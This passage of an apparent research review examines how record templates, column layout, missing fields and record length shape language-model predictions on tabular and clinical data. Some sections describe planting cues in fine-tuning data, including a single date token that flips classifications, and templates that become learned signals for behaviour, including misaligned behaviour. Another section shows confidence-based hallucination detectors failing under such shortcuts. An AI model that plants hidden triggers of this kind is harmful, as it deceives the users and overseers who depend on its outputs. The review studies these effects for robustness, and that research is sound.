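They first checked which datasets Claude already knew. Their memorisation probe removes every example of one class from the prompt and then asks about records from that class. A method that learns only from the prompt can't give a label that it has never seen, so it scores zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer, and to a large extent for two others, on banking and wine. Garnelo and Czarnecki kept 11 of their 19 datasets for the main analyses.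 The probe is relevant to research on format as well, because a model that remembers a dataset's published labels could give stable answers in many layouts without inferring anything from the fields. (Grushina and colleagues used a different probe, which asked models to fill in hidden cells, and it raised suspicions about 2 of their 24 established datasets.)

To test whether a model can still identify the columns when a table is written as plain text, Garnelo and Czarnecki added the correct answers as an extra column. Claude had to find the column that matched the labels and copy it, with up to 60 other columns as distractors. It scored at or near 100% for most table widths. Garnelo and Czarnecki also rounded the numbers to one, four or eight decimal places, which had no effect on average accuracy. Splitting the test records into smaller batches made little difference. On a scale where 0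 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means matching the best conventional method, Claude scored 0.42 with all the records in one message and 0.41 with a quarter of them in each message.

The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them, which let them vary the width while roughly preserving the useful information. As the tables got wider, eight conventional methods stayed level or improved, but Claude got worse. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. The same happened when they spread simple two-column problems over up to 64 columns.

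Earlier experiments on relational locality (placing related cells close together) found that small models lose track of columns in wide tables written row by row. That is an unlikely explanation here, because Claude's success at copying shows that it could find a column, even though it couldn't combine many of them. However, mixed columns have no meaningful names, so Claude also couldn't use the kind of knowledge that helped the models in TabLens. A table with 30 well-named medical fields may be easier than one with 30 random mixtures.

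Garnelo and Czarnecki reject format as the cause of Claude's failures, but this doesn't mean that format has no effect. They used only comma-separated text and didn't compare Claude's answers for the same record in two layouts.

Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026) tested column order directly in *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*. Their system, CASE, uses a language model with 12 billion parameters that they trained further on tables. The language model turns each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a separate model built for tables makes the final prediction from the embedding and the original fields. Across five random column orders, average accuracy on the classification tasks of the CARTE benchmark ranged from 80.7% to 81.3%, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

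The design limits how much the order could matter, because the tabular model reached 78.3% on CARTE even without the embeddings. The language model therefore added only about 2.7 points, and the spread of 0.6 points is about a fifth of that. Schindler and colleagues also replaced the letters in all names and text values with a fixed code, which kept the categories distinct but made the words meaningless. Accuracy with the embeddings then dropped to 78.2%, so their benefit disappeared. As in TabLLM, the words mattered far more than their arrangement.

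### How far the results conflict

Liu and colleagues' results are closer to those from TabLens than the headline figures suggest. Their largest effects came from renaming variables and reversing examples. Changing only the layout, from sentences to JSON, changed GPT-4o-mini's average error on the normal data by 6 to 8% when it learned from examples in the prompt. That isn't negligible, but it fits Grushina and colleagues' finding that layout matters less than other parts of the prompt. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of model can't explain the remaining differences.

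The tasks probably explain part of these differences. In the invented data, the model had only the examples to go on, and ten examples leave room for many different guesses about ten unknown weights, so an irrelevant detail may be enough to change its guess. Column names such as "glucose" and a description of the task narrow the possibilities. If this explanation is right, predictions should be least stable for records full of cryptic codes with few examples to explain them. None of these studies tested that directly.

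The studies also use different measures. Liu and colleagues asked for a number, so any shift in a prediction could show up in the error, but they tested GPT-4o-mini on only one generated dataset for each distribution. Another set of ten examples might have given a figure well below or above 82%. Grushina and colleagues averaged over many datasets, which measures typical performance more reliably but lets gains on some records cancel losses on others. Such averages can help a hospital choose a format for all its patients, but they can't show whether a particular patient's risk score would change if the hospital switched software. For large recent models, these studies don't compare predictions for the same record in two layouts.

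These experiments don't show that a model used layout as evidence of the outcome. Each format change applied to all records regardless of outcome, so the layout carried no information about the answer. GPT-4o-mini's predictions were sensitive to format, but its training examples didn't associate either JSON or sentences with higher or lower values.

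## How does a model learn to rely on the template during training?

When two hospitals use different export formats and have different outcome rates, a model can reduce its errors by using the template. Suppose a model has to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, and two hospitals each supply half of its records. Hospital A writes its records in template A, and 20% of its patients die. Hospital B uses template B, and 5% of its patients die.

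### What the template is worth

Training changes a model's weights so that the outcomes in the data become more probable under the model. The usual measure is the log loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a model predicts a death rate of q for a group in which the rate really is q, its loss in bits per record is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

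A model that knows nothing about individual patients does best by predicting the overall death rate, 12.5%, for everyone. A model that looks only at the template predicts 20% or 5%. The template therefore lowers the loss by

$$H(0.125) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0.20) + H(0.05)\big] = 0.544 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.722 + 0.286) \approx 0.04 \text{ bits}.$$

That is about 7% of the loss.

The template also helps the model rank patients. If each hospital has 1,000 patients, 250 die in total, 200 of them at hospital A. Template A therefore appears in the records of 80% of the patients who died and 46% of the survivors (800 of 1,750). If we pick one patient who died and one who survived at random, the chance that the first has template A and the second has template B is 0.80 × 0.54 = 0.43. In another 47% of pairs, both patients have the same template, and these ties count half. The model can therefore reach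 an AUC of 0.43 + 0.24 = 0.67 without using any values from the records.

Training achieves this gain in small steps. A model that predicts 12.5% for everyone is on average 7.5 points too low for template A and 7.5 points too high for template B. Each update corrects part of the error by raising the score for whatever distinguishes the A records, including their punctuation. In a simple regression on the template alone, the updates stop when the predicted odds of death are 4.75 times as high for template A as for template B (1 to 4 against 1 to 19). Fine-tuning a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" minimises the same loss, so it also pushes the model towards using the template.

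If hospital B then switches to template A, a model that relies on the template alone predicts 20% for patients whose risk is 5%. For every 1,000 of these patients, it predicts 200 deaths, but only 50 occur. The loss on hospital B's patients rises from 0.286 to 0.422 bits, which brings the average over both hospitals to 0.572. This is worse than the 0.544 from predicting 12.5% for everyone, which requires no information about individual patients. The AUC falls to 0.5 because every patient gets the same score.

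### When the content makes the template redundant

Real records contain more than a template. Suppose each one also states whether the patient's illness is severe, and that severe patients die at a rate of 35% and mild ones at 5%, whichever hospital treats them. If half of hospital A's patients are severe and none of hospital B's are, the death rates come out at 20% and 5% as before. The severity field lowers the loss by 0.095 bits, and adding the template lowers it by nothing further. In general, the template is redundant if

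$$I(Y; T \mid X) = 0,$$

where Y is the outcome, T the template and X the content of the record. The left-hand side is the information that the template still gives about the outcome once the content is known.

This condition is hard to meet. It fails if hospital A's patients are sicker in ways the records don't show, or if hospital A treats the same illness less well. A model may also be unable to use the content fully, as Claude Opus 4.6 was with wide tables, and in that case a single cue that stands in for many fields still helps. The template also lowers the loss until the model has learned to use severity. A simple regression would stop relying on the template if training went on long enough, but a large network may not.

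### Real notes from two sources

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study this situation with real text. They split a prediction into two steps. For two hospitals, their formula is

$$P(Y \mid X_Y^{\perp}) = \sum_{Z} P(Y \mid Z)\, P(Z \mid X_Y^{\perp}).$$

Z is the source of a text, and X with the superscript ⊥ stands for features that don't depend directly on the outcome, such as a template. The model infers the source from those features and then applies that source's outcome rate. In the invented case, template A always means hospital A, so the model predicts 20%. After hospital B's switch, each hospital produces half of the records in template A, and the right prediction from the template alone is 12.5%. The model still predicts 20% because it learned the old link between template and hospital.

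Tan and colleagues kept the sources recognisable but changed their outcome rates between training and testing. In training, the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test reversed this. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of source and outcome. With standard training and the reversed test, it was 0.83 for mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, 0.37 for hospital deaths and 0.51 for hate speech.

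Some of these errors would have occurred anyway, since deaths are hard to predict. Tan and colleagues discarded training texts until source and outcome were no longer linked. Worst-group accuracy on the reversed test rose to 0.87, 0.47 and 0.61, even though the models had less training data, which is good evidence that the link caused some of the errors. Stopping training earlier didn't help. The models did well on data with the original link almost from the start, while their accuracy on the reversed data rose slowly or fell.

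None of this evidence isolates the template's effect, because the sources also differ in subject matter. The notes in the drug abuse dataset come from chronic pain patients in Washington state and from intensive care patients in the MIMIC database. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) report in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* that 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes mention drug abuse. They attribute the gap mainly to how the dataset's makers selected notes, so it probably reveals little about the patients. A classifier could recognise the source from words about chronic pain without using any formatting.

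Drops in accuracy at a new hospital have the same problem. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a model fine-tuned on notes from a sleep clinic in Bern fell from an average F1 of 0.92 to 0.88 on MIMIC notes. This may be partly because Bern's doctors often list risk factors together instead of as separate diagnoses, but the patients and the wording also differed. To isolate the template's effect, researchers have to create the link between template and label in the training data themselves.

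### Planted cues

The simplest cue is a single token. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) planted one in *LoRA Users Beware*, a study of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one experiment, they tied a date to one of two classes throughout the training texts. The original model put 14,003 of 25,000 texts in class 0. After training with a date tied to class 0, the model put 24,686 in class 0. After training with a date tied to class 1, it put 24,488 in class 1. The predictions moved towards the class tied to the date, as expected if the model had learned a shortcut. A perfect link is an extreme case, though, since few hospitals would have an export date that always accompanies a patient's death.

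Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a less obvious cue, the grammar of a sentence. They took factual pairs from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and sorted them into four domains: places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each domain one syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech, and used neutral wording. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 such examples and tested whether the models could complete the pairs.

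The test used five versions of each template. Besides the exact wording, there was one with synonyms, one with antonyms, one with random words of the same parts of speech ("disfluent"), and a paraphrase with a different structure. The study illustrates them with a simpler question about Paris. The right-hand columns give the accuracy of the model with 13 billion parameters when the template came from the pair's own domain and when it came from another domain:

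| Version | Illustration | Own domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Putting a pair into another domain's template cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.40. Accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.93 to 0.42, so greater size didn't prevent the drop. In the pair's own domain, antonyms barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that the model relied little on the sentence's meaning.

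The disfluent version keeps the sequence of parts of speech, yet accuracy on it was only 0.13 in the pair's own domain. Grammar alone was therefore not enough, and the model probably relied on a mixture of grammar and familiar words. This matters little for records, because their templates are a mixture of fixed words and punctuation anyway.

A more serious doubt is whether the cue was irrelevant. A person in Wikipedia has a birthplace and an occupation, which the study places in different domains. If a neutral sentence states only that the person has "an association" with something, the template may be the only clue to which fact the question is about. Using it would then be sensible, much as a model should use a field name. The experiment is convincing evidence that fine-tuning can attach a set of answers to a sentence pattern, but weaker evidence that the models relied on the pattern instead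 of better information.

### Memorised pairs and existing models

Memorising that Paris goes with France doesn't fully explain why a model answers "France" to a nonsensical question about Paris. Shaib and colleagues show this by comparing domains. A model that had memorised only the pair would answer correctly in every template, including those from other domains, but accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 in those templates. Memorising the exact prompt doesn't explain the answer either, because substituting synonyms didn't lower accuracy in the pair's own domain.

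They also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training examples that fits data into fixed templates. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms in the templates, accuracy in the two settings was:

| Model | "In-domain" | "Cross-domain" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

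On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick's score again barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation by Llama.

These figures are much weaker evidence than the planted experiment. Shaib and colleagues didn't know which templates had accompanied which examples in training, so they sorted the templates by the models' own answers. A template counted as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly. But a template that fails with its exact wording will usually fail with synonyms too, so a model that was only sensitive to wording would show a similar gap without having learned any link between template and domain. The samples also seem to have been tiny, since GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores on the sentiment task (1.00, 0.50,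 0.25 and 0.88) are all multiples of one eighth when rounded to two decimal places.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because nobody outside OpenAI and Meta knows whether those models trained on FlanV2. The researchers didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### Links of varying strength

Real correlations between template and outcome are seldom perfect, so the effect of partial correlations matters too. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the strength of a correlation in synthetic data. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of them. In the main experiments, a person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise they chose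 the attribute at random. When ρ was high, models asked about people outside this set tended to give the attribute that went with the surname.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tied the attribute to the question's template instead. With probability ρ, a question about an attribute such as profession used one fixed template; otherwise, the program drew a template at random. As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly.

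The models had also learned to answer "I don't know" about unknown people, and they did this less often as ρ rose. In that part of the training, only questions about unknown people used the fixed template, while those about known people used random templates. The models probably learned to treat the fixed template as the signal to decline. They would then refuse some questions about known people when asked in that template, and invent answers about unknown people when asked in another. Wang and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of error, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, models can associate a template with a behaviour as well as with a fact. Other experiments have produced the same kind of association with misaligned behaviour.

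Stronger links between template and attribute also made it harder to detect hallucinations, which are confident but invented answers. Most detection tools rely on signs of uncertainty. Perplexity, for example, is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own answer. With no link, perplexity separated true from invented answers almost perfectly, with an AUC near 1. As the link became stronger, perplexity's performance collapsed, and most of the other detectors got worse too.

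Wang and colleagues explain the general problem with a simplified model in which labels are +1 or −1. Where a cue is present, it predicts the label correctly 99% of the time, so the average label has an absolute value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Elsewhere, labels are random and average 0. The researchers prove that, under certain technical conditions, a predictor that fits all its training data and still generalises will give outputs close to 0.98 in absolute value for new cases with the cue, and close to 0 for new cases without it. A detector that flags outputs whose absolute value is below a threshold such as 0.8 will therefore catch invented answers in the random region but miss them where the cue is present. The proof concerns kernel regression, a mathematical stand-in for very wide neural networks, so it supports the intuition but doesn't show how a particular language model behaves.

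In the hospital example, a model's confidence is therefore a poor safeguard, because a model that has learned the template can be as confident about hospital B's patients after the switch as it was about hospital A's before.

### Agents trained on one prompt wording

Training can also make a model depend on a template that carries no information about the answer. A clear early example comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions instead of showing it correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained models to act in two text-based games, one about household tasks and one about navigating a grid.

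At each step, the prompt contained the possible actions, the goal, a description of the scene and, where relevant, an inventory, much like a serialized record with four fields. Aissi and colleagues wrote this prompt in four ways: as separate lines, as the same lines reordered, with XML-like tags around each part, and as ordinary prose. After training on the first version alone, two Flan-T5 models, with 78 and 780 million parameters, succeeded in more than 90% of household tasks, up from at most 45%. Switching to prose then cut success by more than 30%. In the grid game, switching to tags had an effect of similar size. Larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, showed the same trend.

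Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting. It isn't a formatting shortcut, because every situation in training came in the same template. The 24% change in the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's error with JSON isn't a formatting shortcut either.

The models' internal representations suggest that the reliance on templates began before reinforcement learning. Aissi and colleagues compared these representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the smallest model, different situations in the same template had a similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in different templates had a similarity of 0.38. Both figures barely changed with training. The model already grouped prompts by wording, and rewards on a single wording did not discourage this. Training on all four versions made success more even across them, but the representations still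 clustered by template.

The models also seem to have learned the game itself only shallowly. After they were trained on one wording, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about household tasks rose only from 48.7% to 49.0%.

These were small models, and more pretraining may reduce the problem. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of a 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining. Early checkpoints needed test questions in the same format as the fine-tuning examples, but later ones did about as well with a plain instruction. Agents now start from models with far more pretraining than Flan-T5 had, so a 30% drop may overstate what would happen today.

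Later research on reinforcement learning has mostly studied a different question, whether skills carry over to new subjects. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025) trains an agent only on mathematics and evaluates it on other kinds of reasoning. It uses one XML-based template and treats consistent formatting as an aid to transfer. Consistent formatting may well help as long as the template stays the same, but success on new subjects is no evidence that the agent could handle a new template.

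### The missing test on records

Few studies have directly tested planted links in serialized records. Shaib and colleagues used sentence patterns, and Wang and colleagues used the wording of questions, whereas a record consists largely of field names, delimiters and numbers. Aissi and colleagues' prompts look more like records, but their templates had no link to the right action. Research on health records has compared formats without planting a link. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025), for example, predictions got worse when the records were in XML, probably because the tags add so much text.

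Researchers could run the missing experiment at little expense by taking one set of patient records, using one template for most patients who died and another for most who survived, fine-tuning a model, and then swapping the templates. The model would very probably pick up the difference, since a single date was enough in *LoRA Users Beware*. It is much harder to predict how much weight the model would give the template next to a strong clinical sign such as very high lactate, or how weak the link between template and death could become before the model stopped using it.

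## When are length and missing fields evidence, and when are they shortcuts?

Missing values and chart length, unlike curly brackets, can be evidence about a patient's health. A long chart, for example, usually means the patient has received a lot of care. A model that uses these features may be making a sound inference, or it may have learned patterns specific to one hospital or one piece of software.

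Some templates mark a missing field with a dash or "Not measured", and others omit the line. Omitting lines links record length to missing fields, because a patient with few tests then has a short record.

### What a test order reveals

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) is the classic demonstration that test orders predict outcomes. They studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and measured how well 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive about three years later. For 233 of the tests, an order alone was associated with survival, whatever the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race.

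For 211 of those tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were less likely to die. These 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A missing result can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on the test.

The timing of a test also predicted survival. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with a high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a 4 am order is itself a sign of illness. Agniel and colleagues also compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test) predicted survival. Timing did better for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved the prediction.

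These models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so they don't show that results matter little to a doctor who has the whole chart. But the signal is also strong in larger models. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only demographics, information available at admission and the first day's charges. Although charges show what clinicians did but not what they found, the models reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, close to that of published models that had the full record.

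Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, give a formal definition. Let M be a list of ones and zeros that marks which values somebody measured, X<sub>obs</sub> the measured values and Y the outcome. Missingness is informative if

$$M \not\!\perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid X_{\text{obs}},$$

which means that M still helps to predict Y once the measured values are known. Suppose a hospital orders a lactate test whenever the recorded blood pressure falls below a fixed limit. The gap then adds nothing for a reader who has the blood pressure. If doctors order the test because a patient looks grey, and nobody writes that down, the gap carries information that appears nowhere else in the record.

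### Models without training on the task

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether language models use this information without being trained to. They took 500 emergency patients in a coronary care unit from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The prompt listed measurements from the first 48 hours and asked for the probability that the patient would die. There were four versions:

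- The template dropped the lines for missing values.
- The template printed "Not measured".
- An open instruction asked the model to consider why values were missing.
- An explicit instruction said that gaps reflect a doctor's judgement that the patient is stable, and added: "Use the absence of measurements as a protective signal."

The table gives the log loss for each version. Lower is better, and on the usual natural-log scale a forecast of 50% for everyone scores 0.693. MedGemma is Gemma with further training on medical data.

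| Model | Lines dropped | "Not measured" | Open instruction | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.640 | 0.617 | 0.788 | 0.516 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.595 |

Printing "Not measured" changed the average loss by at most 0.023. A logistic regression improved from 0.579 to 0.518 when it received M as well as the values, so the gaps did contain useful information. The language models mostly failed to use it, at least without help.

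Individual predictions moved in both directions, even where the average stayed the same. Some of that movement would also occur between repeated runs, because each prediction was an average of only five randomly sampled answers.

The open instruction made all four of the larger models worse. The larger Qwen models raised their risk estimates regardless of how many values were missing, which looks more like a general reaction to the word "missing" than an inference from particular gaps.

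The explicit instruction helped every model, but perhaps only by lowering the stated risks. With the lines dropped, the Qwen models' stated risks differed from the observed death rates by 26 to 54 percentage points on average, and were probably too high in most cases. Any sentence that called something "protective" might have lowered them. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, report that about 8% of intensive-care stays in the same database ended in death. If the rate was similar here, predicting 8% for every patient would score about 0.28, better than anything in the table.

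Kobayashi and colleagues have evidence that the language models used the gaps. The explicit instruction tended to improve predictions for the same patients as giving M to the regression did. However, lowering the risk estimate improves the prediction for every survivor, so the two sets of improvements could be correlated even if the language models ignored the gaps. A control prompt containing only the statement that most of these patients survive would help to distinguish these explanations.

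### What examples add

To explain why prompts help, the paper splits a model's error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q_\psi)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q^*)\big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q_\psi)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. p* is the true risk, q* is the model's best possible prediction under any prompt, and q<sub>ψ</sub> is its prediction under the prompt in use. Better placeholders, instructions or examples can reduce the variance, but only changing the model can change the bias.

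The equation doesn't hold in general, though it is a helpful way to think about prompting. For example, if the true risk is 10%, the best reachable prediction is 20% and the actual prediction is 40%, the left side is 0.226 and the right side is 0.128. The proof averages over the true outcomes in one step and over q*'s outcomes in the next. The experimental results don't depend on the equation because they are differences in log loss.

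Adding 50 solved examples to the prompt helped the smallest model, the 4B, most. Its loss fell from 1.069 to 0.836 with dropped lines and from 1.047 to 0.602 with placeholders. The examples in both versions came from patients with the same death rate, so the larger drop with placeholders suggests that the model learned something about the placeholders from the examples. With the examples included, the 4B model's loss was 0.234 lower with placeholders than with dropped lines. The difference shrank to 0.059 and 0.030 for the next two sizes, and the 32B model did slightly worse with placeholders.

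Examples also made the models overconfident. With dropped lines, the 14B model's loss rose from 0.533 without examples to 0.663 with 20, and was still 0.579 with 50. The largest losses came from patients with alarming measurements who survived. Similar patients had died in the examples, and the models predicted death with near certainty. Log loss rises steeply for confident errors, so predicting a 95% risk of death for a survivor gives a loss of 3.0, while predicting 60% gives 0.9.

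Kobayashi and colleagues report that combining 50 examples with the explicit instruction worked best. This held for the 4B and 32B models, but the 14B model did clearly better with the instruction alone (0.426 against 0.515).

### Models trained on patient records

Fine-tuning probably makes a difference. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on patient histories written as text, then removed every numerical measurement but kept the names of the tests. The AUC for predicting death in intensive care fell only from 0.887 to 0.851, and for death in hospital from 0.932 to 0.913. A version of Mistral-7B without this training scored 0.559 on the intensive-care task even with the numbers.

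The trained model could therefore rank patients well from what had happened to them, without any results. However, diagnoses and drugs stayed in the text, and a diagnosis of heart failure is informative in itself, so this doesn't test missingness alone.

### Record length

Length is a proxy for illness too. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a standard physical health scale, where higher numbers mean worse health, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in class 1. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues, 2026) found that recorded outcomes in MIMIC-IV were more common in longer histories. This may be partly because a longer history has more room for an outcome. A longer record can also be a sign of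 survival, since patients who survive longer contribute more observation time, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes.

Unlike the number of tests, the length of the text also depends on the template. In Gupta and colleagues' sentences, a typical clinical event took 7.4 tokens, so roughly 2,160 events fit within their limit of 16,000 tokens. If the template were twice as wordy, half as many would fit. Placidi and colleagues encoded MIMIC-IV in two ways, using special codes instead of sentences. Histories exceeded the model's limit of 2,048 tokens for 14.2% of patients under one encoding and 22.2% under the other. The choice of template or encoding therefore affects whose history gets cut, and the sickest patients are likely to lose the most.

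Truncating records can greatly reduce a model's performance. *TrajOnco* (2026) describes a system for early cancer detection that reads records as XML. Its AUC for lung cancer was 0.614 with only the latest 2,000 tokens of each record and 0.789 with up to 256,000. The average history grew from half a year to 5.7 years, so the gain came with much more content. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-Poro-2-70B fell from 92.6% on the shortest quarter of records to 6.2% on the longest, which exceeded its input limit. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, whose input limit was large enough for these records, fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%.

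Other studies sort records by length and compare the groups, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of content. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that models became less accurate, and made less use of the relevant evidence, as histories grew longer. *SemioLLM* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could infer from written descriptions where in the brain a seizure had started, and found that GPT-4 and Mixtral did best on very short and very long descriptions. A comparison with randomly shuffled groups showed that this pattern wasn't due to chance, but not that length caused it, because long descriptions may mention more symptoms that indicate where the seizure started.

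*How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* (2026) includes a better control. One method of encoding numbers used fewer tokens than the other methods, so more history fitted into the prompt. The researchers trimmed its input to match theirs and concluded that the longer history wasn't the main reason for its good results.

None of these studies changed a record's length while keeping its content fixed. An easy way to do this would be to write "millimetres of mercury" for "mmHg" throughout, as long as both versions fit within the model's input limit. If the longer text made the record harder for the model to process, predictions should become less accurate, with errors towards both higher and lower risk. If the model had learned to treat length as a sign of illness, predictions should shift towards higher risk.

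### Which links survive a change?

A practical test is to ask whether the link between a cue and the outcome survives a change of software, ordering policy or hospital.

New software changes the text of a record but not the patients or their tests, so comparing records from before and after the change shows whether a model is sensitive to format. Kobayashi and colleagues come close to this comparison when they compare records that drop the lines for unmeasured tests with records that mark them "Not measured". The two versions aren't fully equivalent, because a record with dropped lines doesn't show which tests the template could have listed. Adding one sentence that names all of those tests would fix that.

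The presence of a test result can become misleading when a hospital changes its ordering policy. Suppose doctors test lactate only in the 300 of 1,000 patients who look ill. Of those 300, 20% die, compared with 3% of the other 700. The hospital then starts testing everyone. A model that relied only on whether a result was present would now give every patient a 20% risk and predict 200 deaths, when 81 occur. Until the policy changed, an order did reflect a doctor's concern, so the model hadn't learned a formatting shortcut. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) warns that models with indicators for missing values assume the reasons for the gaps stay the same, and that doctors may change what they order in response to the model.

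Moving a model to another hospital is the most realistic test, but its results are the hardest to interpret. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) moves models that predict 48-hour mortality between two hospitals with different patterns of missing data, but acknowledges that the hospitals probably differ in many other ways.

Hiding the ordering patterns from a model can make its predictions worse and less transferable. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, using a natural experiment with 31,692 intensive-care patients. Because hospitals order tests differently at weekends, they trained some models on weekday admissions and others on weekend admissions, then tested both on the same weekend patients. Models that ignored which tests doctors had ordered and when did worse on both accuracy and transfer.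 The model that transferred better had learned to predict the next tests and their timing alongside survival. It was a small network built for laboratory data, and both groups were in the same hospital, so the result may not carry over to a language model that faces a new template.

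## What goes wrong with patient records, loan applications and payments?

Formatting does the most harm when it changes a decision about a person, such as which drugs go on a patient's list or who gets a loan. Researchers have compared formats for decisions like these, but the studies below all ran offline on stored or invented records, so they show what could go wrong in a hospital or bank but don't document actual harm.

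### A list of current medicines

When a patient leaves hospital or moves to another ward, staff check the patient's existing medicines against the new prescriptions. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested whether language models can do the first part of this job, listing the drugs the patient currently takes.

The 200 patients came from Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories. They were 40 to 75 years old and had between 1 and 16 active drugs, with a median of 5. Synthea creates a new FHIR entry for every refill, so someone who has taken the same few drugs for decades can have hundreds of entries. The models had to return the name of every drug with the status "active", exactly as the record spelled it. Pator wrote the records in four formats:

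- Raw JSON keeps FHIR's nested entries in the order of the original file.
- The Markdown table has one row per prescription, oldest first, with a column for status.
- The timeline has one line per prescription, also oldest first, with the status in the line.
- The narrative has one sentence per prescription. Active drugs come first, under the heading "Currently active medications", and past ones follow under a second heading.

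Five open models each processed every patient in every format, which makes 4,000 runs. Four of them had these average F1 scores:

| Model | JSON | Table | Timeline | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.859 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.874 | 0.985 |

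The fifth, BioMistral-7B, is a version of Mistral with extra training on biomedical papers. It scored zero in every format because it mostly produced garbled text or repeated its instructions.

The narrative beat JSON by a statistically significant 19 points for Mistral-7B and 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The differences for Phi and the 70B model were not significant. Pator recommends the narrative for models with up to 8 billion parameters and raw JSON for those with 70 billion or more.

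The evidence for JSON over the narrative at 70B is very weak. Llama-3.3-70B returned a perfect list for 197 patients with the narrative and 196 with raw JSON. JSON had the higher average score only because its few imperfect lists were partly correct, while the narrative's other three replies scored zero because the scoring program couldn't parse them.

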